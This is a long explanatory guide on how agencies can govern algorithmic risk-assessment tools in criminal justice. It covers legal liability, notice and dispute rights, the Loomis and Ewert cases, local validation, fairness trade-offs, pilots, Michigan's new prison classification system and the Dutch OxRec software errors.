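In the United States, a federal statute, Section 1983, lets people sue when state or local officials violate their constitutional rights. But judges are generally immune from claims for damages over their judicial decisions, even mistaken ones. Police officers and many other officials have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they broke a rule that was already clearly established, and that is hard to show for a new kind of tool.

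A city or county has no qualified immunity. But under the Supreme Court's decision in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), it is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, not simply because it employs the person who made the mistake.

The woman would therefore have a difficult case. The judge is almost certainly immune and the officer may be. The county could point out that its written policy prohibited what the judge did. She might do better by arguing that the county knowingly gave officers 12 minutes for a 25-minute check, or routinely ignored its own limits, because a court can treat a settled practice as a custom. She would also have to show that this practice caused her detention and that the detention violated the Constitution, not just the county's rules. State law may give her other claims, but these vary by state.

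A court would also have few specific standards for judging the tool. *Judging Risk* points out that American criminal justice, unlike other areas of law, largely lacks regulations on risk assessment, such as rules on assessment criteria, peer review and standards of judicial review. The county's written limits partly fill that gap, because her lawyer can at least show that the county broke its own rules.

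In Britain, public-law duties fall on the public body itself. Ed Bridges won his case against South Wales Police without proving that any officer had misused the cameras. The data protection regulator reprimanded the Metropolitan Police over a platform that an outside company supplied. A claimant can therefore challenge a bad policy before it leads to a wrongful arrest. But such cases usually end with a ruling or an order about the policy, which may not compensate anyone the policy has already harmed.

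The law may leave the woman without compensation even when everyone agrees that the county made a mistake, so the county shouldn't wait for a court to find it liable. It can authorise the director to offer payment for lost wages when its own records show that a false score contributed to a detention. Detroit paid Robert Williams without admitting liability, but only after a lawsuit that lasted more than three years.

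### Tell the person and give them a way to object

The woman's lawyer found the error because the defence could see the answers behind the score. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that people affected by a substantial-risk tool be able to challenge the decision, get meaningful information about how AI was used in their case, and present new information. It also says agencies should tell the public what a tool does, what it costs and who is accountable for it.

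*Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, an opinion column by computer scientists in Communications of the ACM, argues that if a tool helps to decide whether someone goes free, that person and their lawyer need to know what data it used, where the data came from and how the tool reached its recommendation. The columnists compare an opaque tool to a witness whom the defendant can't cross-examine. They want a description that the people involved can understand, and enough access for independent experts to test the vendor's claims. They don't insist on publishing the source code, which they say may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

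Vendors object that this would expose trade secrets and discourage innovation. The columnists reply that secrecy may be acceptable in software that recommends films but not in software that affects a person's liberty, and that governments can make transparency a condition of purchase. A vendor could also let an expert test the software under a confidentiality order, so that the defence could look for errors without revealing the design to competitors.

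The county gives each person it scores a one-page notice before the hearing. The notice lists the answers behind the score, the source of each answer and the points each one adds. It states that the judge may use the score to choose conditions of release but not to detain anyone. It gives the risk as a number because mock jurors who saw labels such as "high risk" greatly overestimated the probability behind them, according to research cited in Communications of the ACM.

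The notice names an official who can correct the score. If someone disputes an answer, the judge must not use the score until that official has checked the answer. The county requires the check by the end of the next working day. A slower process would be of little use to a person in jail. If 10 of the 400 people scored each month dispute an answer and each check takes half an hour, the checks take five hours a month.

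Some people will accept every answer but argue that the tool doesn't suit their case, for example because it may have been built on data that included few people with a similar record. The columnists want tools to report lower confidence in such cases. The county's simple points system can't do that, so the judge has to hear the argument and decide whether to set the score aside.

### What Eric Loomis could and couldn't check

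Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether a person went to prison or how severe the sentence was.

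The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that using a secret method violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information.

Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, explains why the state supreme court rejected the appeal. Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any that were wrong. He could also have used other facts to argue that the scores were inaccurate.

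Loomis couldn't find out how COMPAS weighted the answers or calculated the scores, because its vendor, Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret. The secrecy also left the two sides disagreeing about whether the tool counted gender as a risk factor, as Loomis claimed, or only compared men with other men, as the state said. The court accepted the use of gender because it made the predictions more accurate, without establishing which side was right.

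The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when diverting low-risk people from prison, assessing whether someone could be supervised safely in the community, and setting the conditions of supervision. Judges could not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they had to give independent reasons for the sentence. These rules are hard to apply together. A judge who diverts one man from prison because of his low score, and imprisons another because he doesn't qualify for diversion, has used the scores to help decide who goes to prison.

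The court also required five warnings in any pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment:

- The vendor has kept secret how the tool weighs its factors and calculates its scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
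- Nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- The developer designed COMPAS for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

*Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a summary by COMPAS's vendor, equivant, is subtitled "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". It quotes the court's condition that judges must observe the limits, but a county that read only the subtitle would miss how narrow the approval was.

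A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that the warnings are unlikely to work. They mention critics' doubts but not how strong the evidence is, so a judge can't work out how much to discount the score. A number can also influence a judge who knows it is unreliable, because people tend to anchor their estimates on whatever figure they see first. The comment suggests that courts exclude tools with secret methods, or restrict them until more studies are available. *Algorithmic Injustice*, another law journal article, argues that the court misapplied precedent.

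Justice Shirley Abrahamson had similar doubts. She agreed with the result but wanted sentencing judges to put the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She criticised her colleagues for refusing to let Northpointe file a brief when the court "needed all the help it could get" to understand COMPAS.

A defendant may need a tool's weights to find a fault in it. In the county's case, the woman's lawyer could see that the page listed two missed hearings that had never happened. If the update had instead doubled the points for a real missed hearing, every answer on the page would have been correct, but a lawyer could still have found the mistake by adding up the county's published points. Loomis's lawyer had no weights to check. The court's best defence is that judges estimated risk long before COMPAS existed, often by intuition, which nobody can validate either, but that argument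 wouldn't help a defendant find a fault in the software.

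## Test the tool on local cases before relying on it

In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's supreme court required warnings about COMPAS, including that nobody had completed a validation study for the state's own population. Local validation matters because a risk tool can work well in one place and badly in another. *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* attributes such variation to differences in the people scored, local policies and how staff use the tool. The study examined 131,899 Minnesota assessments made from 2012 to 2022 with the LS/CMI, a widely used Canadian questionnaire, and found that the tool's predictive performance was only weak to moderate.

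Agencies can go years without testing a tool locally. *New Mexico Corrections Department (NMCD) External Classification Validation Study* (Severson, Guerin and colleagues, 2024) tested tools that the state's prisons had used since 2003 without validating them.

The county's six-month trial covered only phone calls, so the county still has to test how a judge would use the score to choose conditions of release. It tests this in four stages, then decides in writing whether to proceed or stop.

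| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Measure present practice | How often current decisions go wrong, and for whom | Whether a tool would do better |
| Test on past local records | How well scores match outcomes that somebody observed | What detained people would have done, or how staff would react to a score |
| Run the tool silently | Whether it gets the right data in live cases, and how often it disagrees with staff | Whether staff decide better when they see it |
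| Pilot with limited scope | How staff use it and what changes for the people it scores | Rare harms and slow changes |

### Measure present practice

In its framework, the Council on Criminal Justice asks agencies to document how they make decisions without AI, including current outcomes, error rates, fairness and safeguards. For a prison, the consultancy CGL (2025) suggests collecting the number of discretionary overrides and, for each custody level, the misconduct rate and share of prisoners.

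The county already knows that about 64 of every 400 people miss a hearing. It also needs to know how many people the judge orders to attend weekly check-ins, because a tool could reduce missed hearings simply by prompting the judge to supervise almost everyone. The county should collect both figures for several months before the test begins. If text reminders are already reducing missed hearings, a county that compared the test results with a single earlier figure would credit the tool with the reminders' effect.

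### Test on past records, and allow for the missing outcomes

The county's analysts built the points system from the records of 1,000 people whom judges had released. Testing it on the same people would make it look more accurate than it is, because the analysts chose the points to fit them. They should test it on people released in a later year. A state has far more records to work with. RTI International's *Integrated Dynamic Risk Assessment for Community Supervision* describes a Georgia tool that drew on the records of over 160,000 people who began supervision between 2016 and 2019.

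Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, so every test of this kind lacks those outcomes, however many records it uses. Suppose the county's judges detained another 250 people while releasing those 1,000, and 200 of the 250 would have had the "high" label. Among the 300 released people with that label, 90 missed court, or 30%. The true missed-court rate for the label could be anywhere from 18% (90 of 500), if all 200 detained people with the label would have come to court, to 58% (290 of 500), if none of them would have.

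An analyst may count the 200 detained people as never having missed court, and report that 18% missed court. Another may leave them out and report 30%. That figure is right for the whole group only if the detained people resembled the released ones. They probably didn't, since judges had reasons for detaining them. Some of those reasons, such as a threat to leave the state, may not appear in the data.

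How much the missing outcomes matter depends on how the tool is used. Staff phone only people who have been released, so 30% is the right figure for planning calls. A judge deciding whether to detain someone needs to know about the kind of person whose outcome is missing. The county's records therefore support using the tool to plan calls but not to decide on detention, a use the county has already barred for other reasons.

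Conditions of release fall in between, because the records show who came to court with weekly check-ins but not who needed them.

The methods from the studies of bail judges can narrow the range, but they require more cases than a small county has. The county can still publish the range of 18% to 58% instead of a single figure.

### What Canada's prison service failed to check

A tool can also be accurate on average but fail for one group. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered five psychological and statistical tools that the federal prison service used to assess prisoners, including for their risk of reoffending. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, argued that nobody had established that the tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners. The service had known about this concern since 2000 but kept using the tools without doing the research that could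 have resolved it.

Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The court ruled that this duty covered the tools' results and that the service had breached it. At a minimum, the service had to research whether the tools worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on what it found, it might have to change the tools or stop using them for those prisoners.

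Ewert won because the service had good reason to doubt the tools and did nothing to resolve the doubt. The court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected his constitutional claims. The ruling rests on a Canadian statute and doesn't bind an American county, but it sensibly puts the burden of testing the tools on the agency. A prisoner has neither the data nor the money to run a validation study, and the agency has at least the data.

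A small agency may have too few cases to do this alone. Suppose only 12 of the county's "high" defendants are Native American and four of them miss court. That is 33%, close to the overall 30%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 60%. The county should report that it doesn't know whether the score is valid for this group, and pool records with other counties to find out. Until then, the judge should see this warning next to the score.

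### Choose which disparity to limit

Even a large, careful test can produce two conflicting findings about fairness. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people. In Group A, 300 people (30%) reoffend, and in Group B, 150 (15%) do. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and half of the people it flags reoffend.

In Group A, the tool therefore flags 180 people who reoffend and 180 who don't. Since 700 people in the group don't reoffend, the false positive rate is 25.7%. In Group B, the tool flags 90 people who reoffend and 90 who don't. Since 850 people in that group don't reoffend, the false positive rate is 10.6%.

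The vendor can truthfully claim that the tool is equally good at catching reoffenders in both groups and that a flag means the same thing in each. A critic can truthfully reply that a person in Group A who won't reoffend is 2.4 times as likely to get a false flag. Neither has made a mistake, because the three rates are tied together:

false positive rate = catch rate × (share who reoffend ÷ share who don't) × (false flags ÷ correct flags)

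The false positive rate is 0.6 × (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × 1, or 25.7%, for Group A and 0.6 × (0.15 ÷ 0.85) × 1, or 10.6%, for Group B. If the groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that catches any reoffenders and makes any false positives can't equalise the catch rate, the share of flagged people who reoffend and the false positive rate. Better software can shrink the gap by making fewer false positives, but it would have to make none to close it.

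The agency can change which disparity it has, but doing so has a downside. The first row of the table follows from the example, and the other rows show plausible results of moving the cut-off.

| Cut-off | False positives, Group A | False positives, Group B | Caught, Group A | Caught, Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 180 of 700 (25.7%) | 90 of 850 (10.6%) | 180 of 300 | 90 of 150 |
| Higher for everyone | 74 of 700 (10.6%) | 34 of 850 (4.0%) | 120 of 300 | 54 of 150 |
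| Higher for Group A only | 74 of 700 (10.6%) | 90 of 850 (10.6%) | 120 of 300 | 90 of 150 |
| Lower for Group B only | 180 of 700 (25.7%) | 219 of 850 (25.8%) | 180 of 300 | 120 of 150 |

The last row makes the groups nearly equal by wrongly flagging 129 more people in Group B, which helps nobody in Group A. The row above it equalises false positives by giving the groups different cut-offs. If the groups are racial, that means deliberately treating people differently because of race, which the Council on Criminal Justice classes as discrimination and the law may forbid. A higher cut-off for everyone avoids this and cuts the gap from about 15 percentage points to less than seven, but the tool then misses 276 reoffenders instead of 180.

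Which row is right depends on what a flag leads to, as with the county's cut-off, and no calculation can determine it. An agency that uses flags to offer help could reasonably focus on equal catch rates, while one that uses them to impose stricter supervision has a stronger reason to limit the gap in false positives.

If "reoffend" means "get arrested again", part of the difference between 30% and 15% may also reflect where police patrol.

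The Council on Criminal Justice acknowledges that measures of fairness "may conflict" and leaves agencies to choose among them. Its planning template has a space for the measures an agency will track and the thresholds that trigger intervention. An agency should fill in this space before seeing the pilot's results, because afterwards it can pick whichever measure makes the tool look fair. The entry should state which disparity the agency will limit, how large a gap it will accept, which disparity it will tolerate in exchange, and which official made the choice.

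### Run the tool silently

In a silent run, the tool scores live cases but no decision-maker sees the scores. This is cheap and finds faults that tests on old records miss. Old records are often complete because staff have had months to correct them, whereas a live tool has to work with whatever is in the system on the morning of the hearing. The framework has no separate stage for a silent run, and agencies in a hurry may want to skip it despite these benefits.

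The county runs its software silently for three months and scores about 1,200 people. An officer checks 100 randomly chosen scores against the court's records. If the software miscounts missed hearings for 3% of people, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors. This check would probably have found a fault like the one that counted rescheduled hearings as missed, if it affected that many people.

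The county also compares the silent scores with the judge's decisions. If the judge orders weekly check-ins for many people with zero points, somebody should find out why before the judge sees any scores. The judge may know something the score leaves out.

The agency has to decide in advance what staff should do if a silent run produces an alarming score. Suppose a prison's software rates a man as very likely to attack someone. If officers move him because of the score, the run is no longer silent, but if they leave him and he attacks his cellmate, they will have to explain why they ignored the warning. A workable rule is to act only on facts that would have required action anyway, such as a recorded threat, and to disregard the score until someone has shown that the tool works.

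### Pilot the tool, then proceed or stop

The Council on Criminal Justice recommends a pilot of at least six months for substantial-risk tools, with a limited scope and success criteria that the agency sets beforehand. It also calls for experts who work for neither the vendor nor the agency to validate the tool on representative data, compare it with other approaches and publish the results.

The county can use its staff shortage to test the tool. Its officer has time to check nine scores a day, so the judge decides the other 11 cases without a score. If the court clerk picks the nine at random, the county can fairly compare cases decided with and without a score. Over six months, there would be about 1,080 cases with a score and 1,320 without. If the score made no difference and the judge released everyone, the rates of missed hearings in the two groups would rarely differ by more than three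 percentage points by chance. The test could miss a real benefit smaller than that.

Staff need to record what happens in each case. *When AI informs the decision*, a trade article by Fleming and Broaddus for prison and jail staff, sets out a four-month plan for recording what a tool recommended, what staff decided and why the two differed. Four months may be enough to make this a habit, but it is less than the framework's minimum for judging a substantial-risk tool.

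The pilot ends with a formal decision. Under the framework's checkpoint, an agency must not deploy a tool if the pilot reveals constitutional violations or harms it can't mitigate. If the agency can mitigate the problems, it should do so and get approval before deploying the tool. If the pilot succeeds, the agency may proceed. The checkpoint doesn't cover what may be the most common result, a tool that does no obvious harm and no measurable good. Agencies should treat that result as a reason to stop, because the tool still uses money and staff time.

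Suppose that 15% of people miss court and 27% have weekly check-ins in the cases with a score, compared with 16% and 20% in the cases without one. The difference in missed hearings could easily be due to chance, but the difference in check-ins is much too large for that. The judge would be imposing more supervision for no clear benefit, so the county should stop showing the score in court and continue to use it for phone calls. The director and the presiding judge would sign a decision that gives the results, the criteria they had set and their reasons.

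### Michigan's prison classification pilot

Michigan's prison department was due to begin testing a new classification system at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* (Mathews, 2026) reproduces the department's announcement, which says it wants to see how well the tool performs before considering wider use. In 2025 the department brought in Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation that works with agencies in 19 states, to help develop the system. The pilot is too recent to have produced results.

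The department supervises about 32,000 people and has four general security levels, numbered I, II, IV and V. FOX 2's *Michigan prisons using AI to determine inmate potential for violence* describes what each allows. Level I allows the most movement and activities, and focuses on education and preparing for release. At Level IV, staff control movement more closely, and programmes concentrate on behaviour, substance use and finishing high school. Level V has the tightest restrictions. The department acknowledges that people at lower levels may have more access to vocational training and higher education, so if the system wrongly rates a man as violent, he could lose a training place as well as some freedom of movement.

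The largest change for staff may be who makes the assessment. Until now, the head of each prison has appointed a staff committee to do it, according to *Nu este scenariu SF. Unele închisori vor folosi inteligența artificială*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax. FOX 2 reports that prisoners will receive a level based on the new system's determination. The department's announcement calls the system a "tool" and doesn't specify whether it will set the level or recommend one to staff. Nobody outside the department can tell whether a human is in the lead until the department specifies this in writing.

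Reviews will also become continuous, because the new system will use data as they arrive, whereas staff currently enter information on a schedule. Prisoners whose behaviour improves might move down a level without waiting for the next review. Under Louisiana's TIGER, a prisoner could not lower his score by rehabilitating himself. But a false or disputed misconduct report could raise a prisoner's level just as quickly in the new system, possibly before he has had a chance to contest it.

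### What "30% better" could mean

The department expects the system to predict future violence about 30% more accurately. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, notes that the department didn't explain in its announcement how it calculated this. Without that explanation, the figure could describe very different tools.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 male prisoners will be violent in the next year. The current system flags 200 men as dangerous, and 40 of them turn out to be violent. It therefore makes 220 mistakes, missing 60 violent men and wrongly flagging 160 others. If the new system also flags 200 men, an official could describe any of the first three results below as a 30% improvement.

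| Meaning of "30%" | Violent men caught | Men wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 30% more violent men | 52 instead of 40 | 148 instead of 160 |
| Catch rate rises by 30 percentage points | 70 instead of 40 | 130 instead of 160 |
| Makes 30% fewer mistakes in total | 73 instead of 40 | 127 instead of 160 |
| Ranks prisoners 30% further above chance | Depends on the cut-off | Depends on the cut-off |

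The last row refers to a common statistical measure of how often the tool gives a man who will be violent a higher score than a man who won't. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the old system was right 60% of the time, it was ten points above chance, and a 30% improvement on those ten points would bring the new one to only 63%.

Even in the most favourable row, 127 of the 200 men rated dangerous would not have been violent. Whether a better prediction reduces violence depends on what staff do with it, and on whether moving a man to a higher level makes him more or less likely to attack someone.

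It also matters what the developers compared the system with and which records they used. A tool that predicts well for the prisoners in its training data may do worse with next year's arrivals. The source of any gain matters too. In the Georgia evaluation that Warren and colleagues cite, fresher data improved predictions more than machine learning did. If the same is true in Michigan, the staff committees might achieve much of the improvement just by getting up-to-date information.

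### What Michigan has disclosed, and what its pilot should measure

The announcement gives the start date, the developer, the purpose and the plan to test before expanding. It doesn't name the prisons or give the pilot's length, its success criteria, the data the system uses or how a prisoner can challenge a result. It cites a 77% rise in assaults on prison staff and a 54% rise in assaults between prisoners from 2019 to 2024, but those are national figures and don't measure how well Michigan's present classification works, which a baseline has to establish.

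The Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024) proposes a stricter standard, arguing that AI systems with proprietary inputs, weights, data sources or internal workings should play no part in prison classification. It also calls for openness about how people use the output. To meet that standard, Michigan would have to publish far more than it has announced.

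Outsiders will struggle to check the system without the department's help. *Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool* (2021) explains that researchers have neglected prison classification tools partly because the necessary data aren't in public records. For the related paper *Uncertainty in Criminal Justice Algorithms* (2021), researchers obtained such data and built a model that reproduced Pennsylvania's tool so they could study its fairness by sex, age and race. Michigan could let independent researchers study its system in the same way.

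Recidiviz may also examine its own work. In *Dynamic Classification*, it offers to test whether a state's scores predict violence and to suggest changes. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* describes a phased process that grades errors by severity and treats an output as "BAD" if it could lead to the wrong administrative response. For example, a case note might record that a client uses drugs when he said he doesn't.

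This is a good way to check summaries, because a reviewer can compare the note with the conversation. Predictions of violence are harder to grade because of the missing-outcome problem. If the system rates a prisoner as dangerous and he harms nobody, the rating may have been wrong, or closer supervision may have prevented an attack. Under the framework, someone independent of both Recidiviz and the department should do the grading.

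In September 2026, two and a half months before Michigan's start date, the task force published case studies that include one on AI classification tools in state prisons. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Artificial Intelligence*, that case study considers safety, conditions of confinement, access to services, preparation for release and institutional management. It doesn't endorse or reject any product. Michigan's one published performance figure covers only violence, which is part of safety. Under the framework, a prison tool is also judged less favorably if its benefits go to management without improving rehabilitation, or if nobody has checked the claims made for it against current practice. The pilot should therefore measure more than assaults.

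| Measure | Why the department needs it |
|---|---|
| Assaults that caused an injury or appear on video | Misconduct reports depend partly on whom officers watch and choose to write up |
| Moves up and down between levels, by race and age | Assaults might fall only because many more men are in high security |
| Departures from the system's rating in both directions, with reasons | They show whether staff still make the decision |
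| Places in education and training | Prisoners lose these if the system wrongly rates them as violent |
| Disputed entries, and the time taken to correct them | Continuous reviews can act on an error straight away |

The department should make these comparisons between the pilot prisons and similar prisons that keep the old system. A before-and-after comparison would be misleading because, since January, the department has also announced 870 more high-security beds and changes to its protection units. It could choose at random which prisons adopt the new system first, so that the early ones aren't just those with the keenest managers. The pilot covers only men's prisons, so its results won't validate the system for women.

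The announcement gives no end date, so it is unclear whether the pilot will meet the framework's six-month minimum. Even six months may be too short to detect a change in violence. Suppose the pilot prisons and a group of similar prisons each hold 2,000 men, and 4% of men normally commit an assault in six months. If the new system cut assaults by a fifth, 64 men would commit one in the pilot prisons and 80 in the others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. After two years, the same effect would give about 256 men in the pilot prisons and 320 in the others, and chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. Chance would produce larger gaps in real prisons, because a single fight can involve dozens of men.

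Earlier classification projects took much longer than six months. *Internal Prison Classification Systems* (Hardyman, Austin and colleagues, 2002) describes seven years of work with eight states to develop, pilot, introduce and evaluate systems for housing prisoners within prisons. Michigan should be able to spot data errors, overworked staff or a sudden rise in the number of men at Level V within months. But if the department has only a small fall in assaults to report next June, it should extend the pilot in the same prisons before it reclassifies anyone elsewhere.

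## Monitor the system, and stop it when it fails

Michigan's prison department has good reason to watch its new system closely during the pilot. After a pilot, managers may move on to other projects, but the vendor keeps updating the software, court records change and new staff arrive. An agency therefore has to decide in advance what it will keep checking, who will review the results, and what would make it stop using the system.

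### Look for fast signals and slow ones

The county's pretrial service uses its score mainly to choose whom to phone before a hearing. Staff can skip someone with a "high" label or phone someone with a "low" one, and the county counts both as overrides. Some faults in a system like this show up within hours, and others take years to appear.

| What to watch | How to check it | When a fault shows |
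|---|---|---|
| Vendor updates | Run a fixed set of old cases through each new version | Within hours, before the update goes live |
| Inputs | Count blank, impossible or suddenly common answers | Within days |
| Outputs | Compare the share of people labelled "high" with the usual 30% | Within weeks |
| Complaints | Log each disputed answer and how the dispute ended | Within weeks |
| Uses outside the limit | Read a sample of court orders | Within a month |
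| Overrides | Chart skipped calls and extra calls separately | Within a month or two |
| Missed hearings | Compare the actual rate with the figure on the judge's screen | After about three months |
| Errors by group | Apply the fairness measure the county chose before its pilot | After several quarters |
| Reoffending, for tools that predict it | Compare the predicted rate with the actual one | After a year or more |

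The fast checks show whether the software does what its designers intended, and the slow ones show whether its scores predict anything. If a tool estimates the risk of reoffending within two years, nobody can fully check its first forecasts until those two years have passed. An agency that checked only outcomes could miss a simple calculation error for that long.

The Council on Criminal Justice recommends analyzing the performance of substantial-risk tools in real time, with set procedures for investigating and correcting problems. A county with 20 cases a day can do this with a spreadsheet that someone reads every evening.

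Complaints are harder to interpret. If ten people dispute an answer each month and officials usually find two of them right, a month in which seven are right suggests a fault in the records. But a month without complaints doesn't show that the scores are correct, because people can dispute only what they can see.

### Tell a real change in overrides from chance

Suppose staff have overridden the score in 15% of cases over the past year, or about 60 of 400 each month. The number will vary even if nothing has changed. A control chart shows how much variation to expect, by plotting each month's figure between two limits. The limits usually lie three standard errors above and below the average, where the standard error measures how far a percentage typically strays by chance:

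standard error = √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400) = 1.8 percentage points

Three standard errors come to 5.4 percentage points, so the limits are 9.6% and 20.4%, and a month with 39 to 81 overrides falls within them. If nothing changed, a month would fall outside these limits by chance only about once in 30 years.

An override rate of 6%, or 24 overrides, is far below the lower limit. The technical monitor should find out whether staff have started to agree with the score automatically by reading 20 files in which they followed it, checking how long they spent on each, and comparing one officer with another. The fall may also have a harmless cause. If the county has just corrected a fault in its court records, for example, staff will have fewer wrong scores to override. A month outside the limits is therefore a reason to investigate, but is not enough by itself to suspend the tool. The monitor should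 also investigate a rate above 20.4%, because staff may have noticed a fault before the monitor did.

A slow decline is harder to catch, because if the true rate fell to 11%, about four months in five would still be within the limits. The county therefore also investigates after eight months in a row below 15%, which would rarely happen by chance.

An office with 40 cases a month can't use the chart this way. The standard error is 5.6 points, so the lower limit falls below zero and even a month without overrides wouldn't cross it. If the true rate fell to 6%, the office would typically see two or three overrides a month instead of six, but even if the rate hadn't changed, chance would produce two or fewer in about one month out of 20. Pooling six months gives 240 cases and a lower limit of 8.1%. The office would then have about a 90% chance of detecting the fall, but only after half a year.

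Reading files is quicker. If staff have stopped checking a third of the cases in which they follow the score, a random sample of ten files from those in which they followed it has about a 98% chance of including at least one unchecked case. The reader has to compare each file with the court record, because an unchecked file can look complete.

The total override rate can stay normal while staff behaviour changes. Suppose staff used to skip 20 "high" people a month and phone 40 "low" ones. If they now skip five and phone 55, the total is still 60, although they override the "high" label far less often. The county would miss this change if it charted only the total. Even with separate charts for "high" and "low" overrides, it couldn't detect a fault that was there from the start, because the "normal" rate already includes the fault's effects.

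### How a Dutch risk tool gave wrong answers for seven years

Probation officers in the Netherlands advise prosecutors and courts about suspects and convicted people. In 2018 they began using OxRec, a tool from the University of Oxford that estimates the chance of reoffending within one or two years and rates it low, medium or high. The Dutch version uses 13 facts about a person, including age, drug use, income and a score for the neighbourhood. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), published by the Dutch justice inspectorate in February 2026, concluded that the probation service had never applied OxRec correctly.

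The inspectors found three faults in the program code, all present since the tool was introduced. The software had swapped the formulas for people in detention and people outside it, so it overstated the risk for those who had not been detained and understated it for those who had. It also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Finally, it gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 when predicting reoffending of any kind.

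To estimate the effect, the inspectors compared the service's results with the correct ones for every possible combination of answers (more than 2.9 million).

| Prediction | Right category | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent reoffending | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

The category was therefore wrong for about 21% of combinations for any reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. Staff used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, but the simulation can't show how many people received a wrong rating, because it counted each combination once, however rare it is among real people.

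Real ratings may have been too high more often than the table suggests. The swapped formulas raised the estimates for people outside detention, and long detentions probably make up a much larger share of the simulation than of the real caseload. Three of the tool's four categories for time in detention cover six months or more, while the real caseload includes suspects awaiting trial. The inspectors did not count the people affected or examine how the ratings influenced advice and sentences.

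The simulation also included the effects of two deliberate choices. The service had removed two items as factors: migration background, to avoid discrimination, and severe mental illness, because the Dutch data didn't cover it. It then treated everyone as free of severe mental illness and gave everyone about 31% of the weight for a migration background, without recalculating the other weights. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry's letter to Parliament, attributes the whole 21% to software faults and doesn't mention these choices.

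Officers had little chance of finding the faults in OxRec, because their screens didn't show how much each answer counted. They saw its result just before they gave their final judgement, and were told in a training podcast that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. Their final judgements still differed from OxRec's result in 22% of cases, which would have looked like healthy independence on a control chart.

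The service had not revalidated OxRec since its introduction and had run too few software tests to catch the faults. But researchers had published the formula, so anyone with a spreadsheet could have calculated the risk for one prisoner and one person outside detention, and compared the results with those the software displayed.

The inspectors warned the service's boards in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but did not pause OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, staff would have used the tool about 25,000 times between the warning and the pause. In a written exchange with a member of Parliament, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), the responsible minister said that the service needed the time to prepare new working arrangements, and that it had not seemed possible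 to pause the tool responsibly any earlier.

Officers already assessed nine areas of a person's life, such as housing, work and addiction, before they opened OxRec, so they had another method. The service itself described the tool as a "mirror" for officers' judgement. An abrupt stop could still have disrupted advice to the courts, but arranging to work without the tool should not have taken seven months. Adding a warning to every report would have taken much less preparation than a pause.

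### Reassess on a schedule and after certain events

The Council on Criminal Justice advises agencies to fully reassess substantial-risk tools every year and low-risk tools before renewing the contract. An agency that had followed the yearly schedule from 2018 would have reassessed OxRec at least six times before the Dutch inspectors arrived. But it would have found the swapped formulas only if someone had tested the software as well as reviewing the paperwork.

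Some events call for an immediate new assessment. The framework describes these events in general terms, so the county defines each one specifically enough for its staff to recognise it.

| Event in the framework | The county's trigger |
|---|---|
| The tool changes | A new version gives any of the old test cases a different score |
| Its use expands | Another agency asks for scores, or the county starts scoring a group that its tests left out |
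| Performance worsens | Overrides leave the control limits and an inquiry finds no innocent reason |
| Concerns about rights arise | The gap in false positives between groups exceeds the county's limit for two quarters in a row |
| Laws or policies change | The state amends its bail law |
| A better alternative appears | Text reminders work so well that phone calls add little |

The framework also treats an AI feature that a vendor adds to ordinary software as a new AI tool, which is sensible because such features can arrive in a routine update.

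The framework is much less clear about who should carry out the new assessment. Its appendix on monitoring states that "Vendors should immediately return to conduct a new, full assessment" after one of these events. "Vendors" may be a drafting error, since elsewhere in the framework the agency's own team does the assessing and independent experts validate substantial-risk tools. But an agency that followed the appendix literally would ask a company to judge whether its own product had become unsafe, and the company could lose the contract if it said yes.

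The vendor knows what it changed and may hold the logs, so the county's contract requires it to supply the data, the documentation and an engineer who can answer questions. An outside expert does the assessment and sends the result to the system owner, with a copy to the vendor. The vendor can dispute the findings in writing but can't edit them.

### Choose people who can find the fault

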